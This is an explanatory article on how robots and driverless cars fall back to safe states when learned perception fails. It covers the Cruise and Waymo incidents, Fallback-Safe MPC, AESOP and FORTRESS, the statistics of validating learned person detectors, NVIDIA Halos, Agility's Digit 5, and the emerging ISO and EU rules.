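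Work on the standard officially began in May 2025. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade association, named falls after a loss of power as one of the new hazards it must cover. According to her account in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved, and they aim to publish the standard in about May 2028.

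By June 2026 the standard had reached stage 30.20, when the committee begins consultation on a draft. TecnoAndroid reported in September that the committee was still reviewing it and that ISO's member countries would vote on it later. If both schedules hold, Digit 5 will be on general sale several months before the standard appears.

The standard will apply only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It does not cover homes, or robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. A planned second part will cover integrating robots into specific applications. A humanoid that meets the first part could therefore still be unsuitable for a home kitchen, where a child might be asleep on the floor beside it.

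### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Stopping a car can be dangerous if it stops in the wrong place. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph.

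In its recall report to NHTSA that November, Cruise wrote that its collision detection software had misclassified the impact as a side impact. The software therefore commanded the car to pull over out of traffic when the car should have remained stationary. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera until the final stop, but that the software failed to classify or track them.

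Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape on a busy road, because a stationary car could cause another crash. The fault was in how the software chose between two fallbacks. It had to choose immediately after a collision, when the scene was unlike ordinary driving and the car's sensors had a poor view of the person. As with the cat under the Waymo taxi, the additional harm came when a stationary car moved off without confirming that the space beneath it was clear.

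Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash. It estimated that, without the change, a comparable collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such a rare event is hard to find in test drives, so designers need to analyze in advance what the car should do after a collision. A cautious design would keep the car still unless it could rule out a person underneath, even if the car sometimes blocked a lane.

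### Waymo's cars in the December 2025 power cut

Stopped cars can cause serious trouble when many of them block lanes at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some Waymo taxis stood still at junctions and added to the congestion.

Waymo explained in a company post three days later that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that a car sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but they sent so many of these requests that a backlog delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars.

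Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer. If only 35 requests arrived each minute, the same staff would keep up.

Waiting for help as a fallback relies on cars needing it at different times, but a power cut can make many need it at once, which is a common-cause failure. Each car's decision to wait may have been reasonable, but together the cars obstructed streets that emergency vehicles might need. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. This reduces the demand for help but removes a human check in some cases, so the software has to be right more often.

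### Keeping a way out open

A robot can also reach a position in which every available fallback is dangerous. A drone over a busy road has nowhere safe to land, so an alarm raised there comes too late. Sinha and colleagues designed Fallback-Safe MPC (model predictive control) for this problem. In model predictive control, a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

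Engineers start by identifying a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can remain safe without its learned perception model. Let *x* be the robot's state and *y* the measurements that remain trustworthy, such as speed from a wheel sensor. A recovery policy π_R chooses commands from *y* alone. If *f* gives the next state and *w* stands for disturbances such as wind, then *X*_R is a recovery set if

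*f*(*x*, π_R(*y*), *w*) ∈ *X*_R for every *x* in *X*_R and every allowed *w*.

Once the robot is inside, it can stay there in any wind. A drone that has landed in a field does this by leaving its motors off.

The robot may then take a step only if a route into the recovery set will still exist afterwards. At each step it computes two plans, which must begin with the same command. The normal plan uses the perception model's estimates to pursue the task, while the fallback plan leads to the recovery set using only trustworthy measurements. If the alarm comes after that first command, the robot can carry out the rest of the fallback plan.

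The fallback plan also has to allow for ordinary errors in the position estimate, since a perception model is never exact, even when it is working properly. The computer therefore tracks a region of possible positions instead of a single path, and the whole region must avoid obstacles and end up inside the recovery set.

Suppose an aircraft taxiing along a runway must stay within 6 m of the centre line. Its estimated position may be wrong by 1.3 m and its estimated heading by 7°, and its fallback is to brake in a straight line at 1 m/s². From 5 m/s it needs 12.5 m to stop, and a 7° heading error would carry it 1.5 m sideways over that distance. Adding the position error gives 2.8 m, so an aircraft that seems to be heading straight must keep its estimated position within 3.2 m of the centre line. From 10 m/s it needs 50 m to stop and could drift 6.1 m sideways, which would take it past the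 6 m limit even if it started on the centre line, so it has to taxi more slowly.

Two drone simulations show that the right fallback depends on the task. In one, the drone was using a camera to land when its vision failed. The safest response was to abort the landing and climb into open space, and the drone crashed when its planner assumed that vision would always work. In the other, the drone had to cross a road, and its recovery sets were the ground on either side.

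Fallback-Safe MPC kept the drone within reach of the near side of the road, slowed it down, and crossed only when it had found a route to the far side. With a planner that looked for a fallback only after the vision had failed, the drone came down on the road. Sinha and colleagues gave the drone a perfect alarm in both simulations, so these tests cover only the planning.

### Calibrating the alarm

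The alarm sometimes misses a failure of the perception model, and the guarantee depends on how often this happens. The monitors in the previous section mostly used conformal calibration on successful runs, which limits false alarms. Sinha and colleagues instead calibrate on recorded perception faults, which limits missed failures.

They first define a fault as an estimate whose error is larger than the planner can tolerate. In each calibration run that contains a fault, they record the monitor's score when the fault begins. Suppose there are 49 such scores, and the alarm goes off whenever a new score exceeds the fourth-lowest. By the same ranking argument as for false alarms, the alarm would have an 8% chance (4 in 50) of missing the next fault from the same conditions.

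More generally, with *n* recorded faults and a chosen setting *δ*, the probability of a missed fault is at most

*δ* + 1/(*n* + 1).

Engineers need more than 19 recorded faults to guarantee a limit of 5% with an alarm that doesn't go off constantly, and more than 999 to guarantee 0.1%. A robot that works near people might need a limit much lower than 0.1%, which would require far more recorded faults.

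The limit still holds with a poor detector, but the robot becomes less available. If the detector's scores barely distinguish faults from normal operation, the calibrated threshold will be so low that the robot stops all the time.

### The aircraft in the rain

Sinha and colleagues tested Fallback-Safe MPC in the taxiing simulation mentioned earlier, varying the type, severity and starting time of the bad weather. The perception model was trained on 40,000 clear-morning images. Without the method, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 rainy runs. The fallback was to brake to a standstill. The alarm used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct familiar images and tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly.

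The alarm was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on another 900. The share of missed faults stayed within the calculated limit at every setting. Even with a limit of 5%, the alarm almost never stopped an aircraft whose perception model had no fault during the run. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

In over 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped, it would have failed if it had continued. The other stops were unnecessary in hindsight, and many probably followed a perception error that exceeded the planner's bound but would have done no harm. The aircraft had to stay stopped after an alarm because the method has no safe rule for resuming normal operation.

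These are strong results for a perception model far outside its training data, but the alarm was calibrated on runs with the same mixture of conditions as the test runs. If the aircraft met smoke and no calibration run had included it, the limit on misses would no longer hold. The formula would need an extra term for the difference between the calibration conditions and the new ones, and engineers usually can't calculate that term.

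The simulation also treats an aircraft stopped on the runway as safe, which would be false on a real runway with another aircraft about to land. The mathematics guarantees that the robot reaches the recovery set, but engineers have to choose a set that is safe.

### Choosing between fallbacks with a language model

A drone may have several recovery sets, such as a field, a flat roof and its launch site, and the right choice can depend on what is unusual about the scene. Smoke from a roof is a reason not to land there. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) presents AESOP, a method that uses a language model to make this choice.

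AESOP works at two speeds. A small model converts a description of each scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings from normal operation. This check is quick enough to run continuously. If the scene looks unusual, a larger language model evaluates whether the difference matters and which fallback fits. It can also let the robot continue, which a plain novelty alarm can't.

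The larger language model takes time to answer, and the robot keeps moving meanwhile. At 5 m/s, a drone flies 15 m during a three-second query. AESOP's planner therefore keeps several recovery sets within reach for as long as the answer may take. For example, a drone that could land in a field or on a roof must slow down or turn before the field is out of reach, even though the language model might later choose the roof.

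The method was tested on descriptions of unusual scenes and on drones, among other systems. The quick check detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned about each scene in words. This is encouraging for small onboard computers, but choosing the right fallback is a separate task. The planner guarantees that the robot can reach the chosen recovery set, but not that the language model is right to judge it suitable for the situation.

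### FORTRESS

AESOP chooses from fallbacks that engineers have prepared. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) consider such fixed lists impractical in open surroundings, where too many things can go wrong. During normal operation, their method, FORTRESS, finds and saves places the robot could go in an emergency.

Engineers or a language model describe a general kind of safe place, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone. A vision-language model marks suitable points in the camera image, and the robot uses its depth sensor to convert them to positions. Querying the vision-language model can take several seconds, so the robot does this before an alarm. The points need checking because the model sometimes picks a place near people or cars.

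A language model also lists about ten ways in which the surroundings could become dangerous, such as "near human" or "high temperature". FORTRESS turns each of these phrases into an embedding. It then measures how close descriptions of ordinary, safe scenes come to the phrase, and sets a threshold that most of them stay beyond. When the robot detects new objects, it measures their description in the same way. For a description at distance *s* from a danger with threshold Δ, the cost is

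*θ* = Δ − *s*,

and a positive value marks the place as unsafe. Suppose the threshold for "worker injury" is 0.40. A ladder at a distance of 0.50 gets −0.10, so the robot may pass it. A person on a ladder at 0.30 gets +0.10, so the robot must keep away, even if its safe data include both people and ladders.

After an alarm, a conventional planner searches for a path to one of the saved places. It compares paths by their worst point, so a long, harmless stretch can't compensate for one step through a fire. The planner can run this search without an answer from the slow language model.

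Ganai and colleagues tested the danger check on invented scenes for boats and road vehicles, and on data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot that explored a room under construction. They compared it with language models that judged each description on the spot. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. The first three rows show results for FORTRESS with different embedding models.

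| Method | Boat | Road vehicle | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, Voyage AI | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS, Qwen2 | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| FORTRESS, OpenAI | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 61% | 64% |
| o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 86% | 85% |

FORTRESS had the best score in every column, but with a different embedding model each time, and an engineer has to choose one before deploying the robot. The Voyage AI model, which did best on boats, would have been a poor choice for ANYmal. Listing specific dangers clearly improved accuracy. When the team measured only the distance to the word "safe", balanced accuracy was between 50% and 63%.

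The averages also don't show which errors each method made. On the ANYmal data, the best version of FORTRESS caught 82% of the dangerous descriptions and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. The slower o4-mini caught all the dangerous ones but flagged 30% of the safe ones. o4-mini's errors may be preferable for a robot with many possible routes, but if a drone has little battery left and only one roof in reach, wrongly flagging that roof could be more dangerous than missing a hazard on it.

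Ganai and colleagues report that FORTRESS also improved safety and the rate of successful plans in simulation and on a physical drone. However, its flexibility depends on object detectors that must describe the scene throughout the retreat, whereas Fallback-Safe MPC moves the robot to a place where it no longer needs its perception model. If smoke has triggered the alarm and also hides a person on the roof, FORTRESS may treat that roof as empty.

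## Can a learned model serve as the failsafe?

A learned model can trigger a stop, and several companies are building robots that use one to detect people. But no maker appears to have published evidence that such a model fails rarely enough to be a person's only protection. Such evidence is hard to obtain, and it loses value when the robot moves to a new site or receives a new model.

### Why a robot might need to recognise people

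A safety laser scanner stops a robot for a pallet just as it does for a person. A truck that needs only two metres of clear floor can still operate this way, but a humanoid may need much more. In the earlier example, Digit had to start reacting when a walking person was still 5 m away. A scanner field with that radius would contain a rack or a pallet almost anywhere in a warehouse, so the robot would hardly ever move. Engineers could make the scanner ignore racks and walls marked on a map, but pallets move, and a person may be standing against a rack.

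A humanoid also has to reach into shelves and pick up boxes, so it must approach objects while keeping away from people. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a humanoid maker says that a robot coming down an aisle must first recognise that a person is "a human, not a stone pillar" and then make itself harmless. The speaker says the company has solved this. Samuel Reeves, chief executive of the controller maker Fort Robotics, described a more demanding requirement to Mint. The robot must determine a person's position and pose reliably enough to base safety decisions on them.

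Detectors trained on many images are much better than hand-written rules at recognizing people, who may be standing, kneeling or half hidden by a box. Staff could wear radio tags instead, but a visitor without a tag would have no protection.

Some makers reduce the need for recognition by building robots that can do less harm. Brad Porter, who runs the robot maker Cobot, told Mint that the company's wheeled robots move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. This approach isn't an option for Digit 5, a heavy robot meant to lift 22.7 kg loads.

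### How a learned detector can fail

The detector can receive an out-of-distribution input. For example, a worker in a hooded cold-store suit may look unlike anyone in the training images. If the detector outputs "no person", the robot keeps moving without any component having failed. A second copy of the same network wouldn't help, because it would make the same mistake. A laser scanner would stop the robot whatever the worker was wearing.

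Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an article from a trade-union perspective, describes a hypothetical forklift with a learned emergency brake. The system doesn't recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, so the driver has to brake. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Real systems present the same difficulty, because a neural network has no single broken part that an engineer could find, such as a welded contact in a relay.

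A network with fixed weights will normally give the same output every time it receives the same image. Mint's contrast between "deterministic" industrial robots and "probabilistic" humanoids that use AI is therefore slightly misleading when applied to a detector. Engineers can't predict which images a detector will receive, so its failure rate depends on the site as well as on the detector itself.

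### Three million hours without a failure

Engineers calculate the failure rate of a conventional device, such as a scanner, largely from the known failure rates of its parts. They can do the same for the computer that runs a neural network, but they have to measure how often the network itself overlooks a person, because it has no parts with known failure rates.

Suppose that a detector fails dangerously at an average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that it gets through *T* hours without a failure is e^(−*λT*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit, the test must be long enough that a detector exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

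e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*

The upper limit for performance level d is one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing that a detector stays below that limit requires about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

| Limit (dangerous failures per hour) | Hours without a failure | Time for 100 robots running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3.4 years |
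| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |

Robots that work eight hours a day need three times as long to complete the test as robots that run around the clock. If one failure occurs during the test, the total required for the limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour rises from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. Even a detector with half the permitted failure rate would have a 78% chance of failing the 3-million-hour test, which allows no failures.

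Engineers can speed this up by staging encounters. If a robot normally meets a person ten times an hour, 3 million hours contain 30 million encounters. With a staged encounter every ten seconds, 100 robots could complete that many in about 35 days. However, the actors would wear only the clothes and take only the postures that the testers had thought of, so the results would provide little evidence about other clothes and postures. Simulated encounters have the same limitation.

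Counting camera images doesn't help either, because successive images of the same person are nearly identical, even though a robot recording 30 images a second collects 108,000 an hour. Robots at the same site also aren't fully independent. If the staff get new uniforms that the detector can't recognise, all 100 robots may begin to fail in the same week.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. If a robot fails to detect a person who happens to step aside, the miss may leave no sign unless another sensor or an observer records it.

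### A new site or a new model

The 3 million hours support a claim about the mixture of conditions in which the robots collected them. Suppose 1% of those hours, or 30,000, came from cold stores, where workers wear hooded suits. Without a failure, those 30,000 hours show only that the failure rate in cold stores is below about 10⁻⁴ per hour. For a customer who installs the robot in a cold store, that bound is a hundred times weaker than the headline figure. Hours from robots behind barriers are also of limited use, because few people come close to the robots.

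A model update also undermines the evidence, as Jackson and colleagues noted for self-driving cars. A detector that has improved on average may have become worse at recognising kneeling people. If the maker updates the model every three months, 100 robots collect 219,000 hours between updates. That supports a limit of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 14 times the level d maximum of 10⁻⁶. Meeting that maximum within three months would take about 1,370 robots.

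Engineers can reuse recorded images to check whether the new model still finds every person the old one found. This catches some errors with little effort, but only in situations that the robots have already recorded, and it works less well if the cameras have also changed.

Agility Robotics wants to base its use of AI in safety functions on two principles that address these problems. The first is to measure how well the models perform, identify why they fail, and manage the remaining risk. The second is to monitor deployed robots for unanticipated conditions and declining performance, which implies that testing before deployment won't be sufficient. Some of the evidence would then come from robots already working near people, so they need another safeguard while that evidence is collected.

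### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

In 2026, NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software for robots that use AI in safety functions. Its computer, IGX Thor, combines a powerful processor for neural networks with a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clocks and connections. NVIDIA describes the island as "SIL 3 capable". SIL 3 is the second-highest of four levels in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and requires a rate below one dangerous failure per 10 million hours.

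That figure doesn't apply to detecting people. Suppose the safety island fails dangerously once in 100 million hours and the neural network misses a person once in 100,000 hours. The whole function then fails about once in 100,000 hours, and a more reliable safety island would make almost no difference.

Halos also includes a design called Outside-In Safety, which uses cameras mounted in the building. It processes their images in four steps:

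- A learned perception system detects and tracks people and vehicles across the cameras and reports events, such as a person entering a marked area.
- A runtime monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and out-of-distribution images.
- Another program combines the events from several cameras, passes on those with high confidence and discards any that arrive too late.
- A simple rule-based program on the safety island then decides whether to stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off its onboard safety functions.

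Muting means switching off a safety function. NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the onboard sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. The external system mutes those sensors while the forklift is in the trailer and the loading area is empty. It switches them back on if a worker enters the area or the monitor detects poor images, for example because a lamp has failed or steam has covered a camera.

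Muting the scanner makes a missed detection by the cameras much more serious. NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* also describes cameras that watch blind corners and slow a robot when someone approaches. If these cameras miss a person, the robot still has its own scanner. In the trailer, the scanner is off because the cameras have detected nobody there. If the trailer cameras missed one entry in 1,000 and workers entered 20 times a day while the scanner was muted, a worker would go undetected about once every 50 days.

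A high confidence threshold in the filtering step prevents false stops, but it may also discard a low-confidence detection of a worker half hidden by a pallet. Discarding a late message is safe only if the missing message ends the muting. Engineers can change both rules at each installation, so safety depends on how each one is configured.

The fallback for unfamiliar images is sensible, since the forklift returns to a scanner that doesn't need to recognise anything. But the fallback works only if the monitor raises an alarm. NVIDIA's examples are dim light, steam and blocked cameras, which affect the whole image. A worker in an unusual suit under good lighting is harder to flag, because most of the image looks normal. NVIDIA gives no miss rate for the monitor or the detector, and no figures for its claim of fewer false stops.

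### Digit's human detection

Agility's fifth-generation Digit will run its person-detection software on an IGX Thor inside the robot. Digit's safety controller is separate from its motion planner, but it still relies on that software to detect people.

Agility is using NVIDIA's inspection laboratory to check Digit's safety software and AI components against existing standards. The US accreditation body ANAB has accredited the laboratory, but NVIDIA runs it and sells the platform it inspects. An outside company such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions must still certify the finished robot. According to techAU, Agility expects Digit 5 to carry the CE mark, which is required for sale in the European Union.

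Google DeepMind is more cautious about its Gemini Robotics models. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the models can detect people entering the robot's working area and are designed to stop work when this happens. It adds that the feature is part of ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It also makes testers responsible for using the models safely.

These products are at different stages, and some of the terms in the announcements sound more final than they are.

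| Product or feature | What the company reports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Halos Core, the basic software | Certified to automotive safety standards; early access for robotics | That a robot using it detects people reliably |
| Safety island in IGX Thor | SIL 3 capable | The failure rate of a complete safety function |
| Trailer loading with external cameras | TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept | Certification of a working installation |
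| Human detection on Digit 5 | In development, with certification to follow | A performance level or failure rate |
| Gemini Robotics stopping for people | Research feature, not safety-rated | Any guaranteed level of protection |

### ISO/IEC TS 22440

Engineers have long had standards for calculating how often a relay or a scanner fails, but not for a safety function that contains a neural network. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, took a first step with TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which describes risk factors and available methods. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

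Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, the guidance covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from a machine controlled by AI, and the use of AI to design safety functions. A learned person detector that stops Digit belongs to the first group, and a laser scanner on a truck with a learned planner belongs to the second. The standard therefore doesn't rule out a learned failsafe, and it also covers the traditional separation of the failsafe from the learned controller.

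TS 22440 is still a draft, with no date yet for when users can start applying it, so a company that says it follows TS 22440 is following a draft. ISO/IEC registered the part on requirements in May 2024 and says the comment period for a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. NVIDIA still called the specification "upcoming" when it launched Halos. Once published, the specification will be voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

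### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is binding law. The EU published it on 29 June 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Revision of the Machinery Directive (REFIT)*, and it applies from January 2027. It covers robots in factories and warehouses but generally not road cars.

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on Machinery* (2023) requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" before they go on sale, whether sold separately or built into a machine. The stated reasons are that such systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and are connected to other systems. For most other products, manufacturers may assess conformity themselves, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

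It is unclear whether this rule covers a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory, as most person detectors probably do. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". An explanatory passage excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed functions, and a maker could argue that a frozen network fits this description. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it doesn't, because the model's behaviour evolved during training and remains hard to predict afterwards. If so, most machine-learning components in safety functions need an outside assessment. Intertek offers testing services, so it has a commercial interest in this broader reading. Still, opacity and dependence on data are as much a problem in a frozen network as in one that keeps learning.

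Under the regulation, manufacturers must include foreseen software updates in their risk assessment. An unforeseen change requires a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that it creates a hazard or increases a risk and also makes certain new protective measures necessary. A routine update to a person detector may not meet that definition, even though the maker no longer has 3 million hours of evidence for the model in use.

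### Requirements still to come

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was going to add requirements for learned safety components, such as rules on data quality. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, exempts machinery from the direct application of those requirements. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation, with a deadline of August 2028 according to Social Europe.

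Industry groups had argued that two overlapping laws would duplicate work. Social Europe replies that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that workers now have to wait for protections whose content nobody knows. It also claims that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. This is mostly fair, but the regulation does require manufacturers to assess foreseeable hazards from self-evolving behaviour. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, points out that the regulation's essential safety requirements apply in full during the wait, and that manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act.

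The EU is among the first markets outside North America for Digit 5. If general sales begin at the end of 2027 as planned and the Commission uses all the time it has, the robot could work beside people in European warehouses for seven months before the AI-specific requirements exist.
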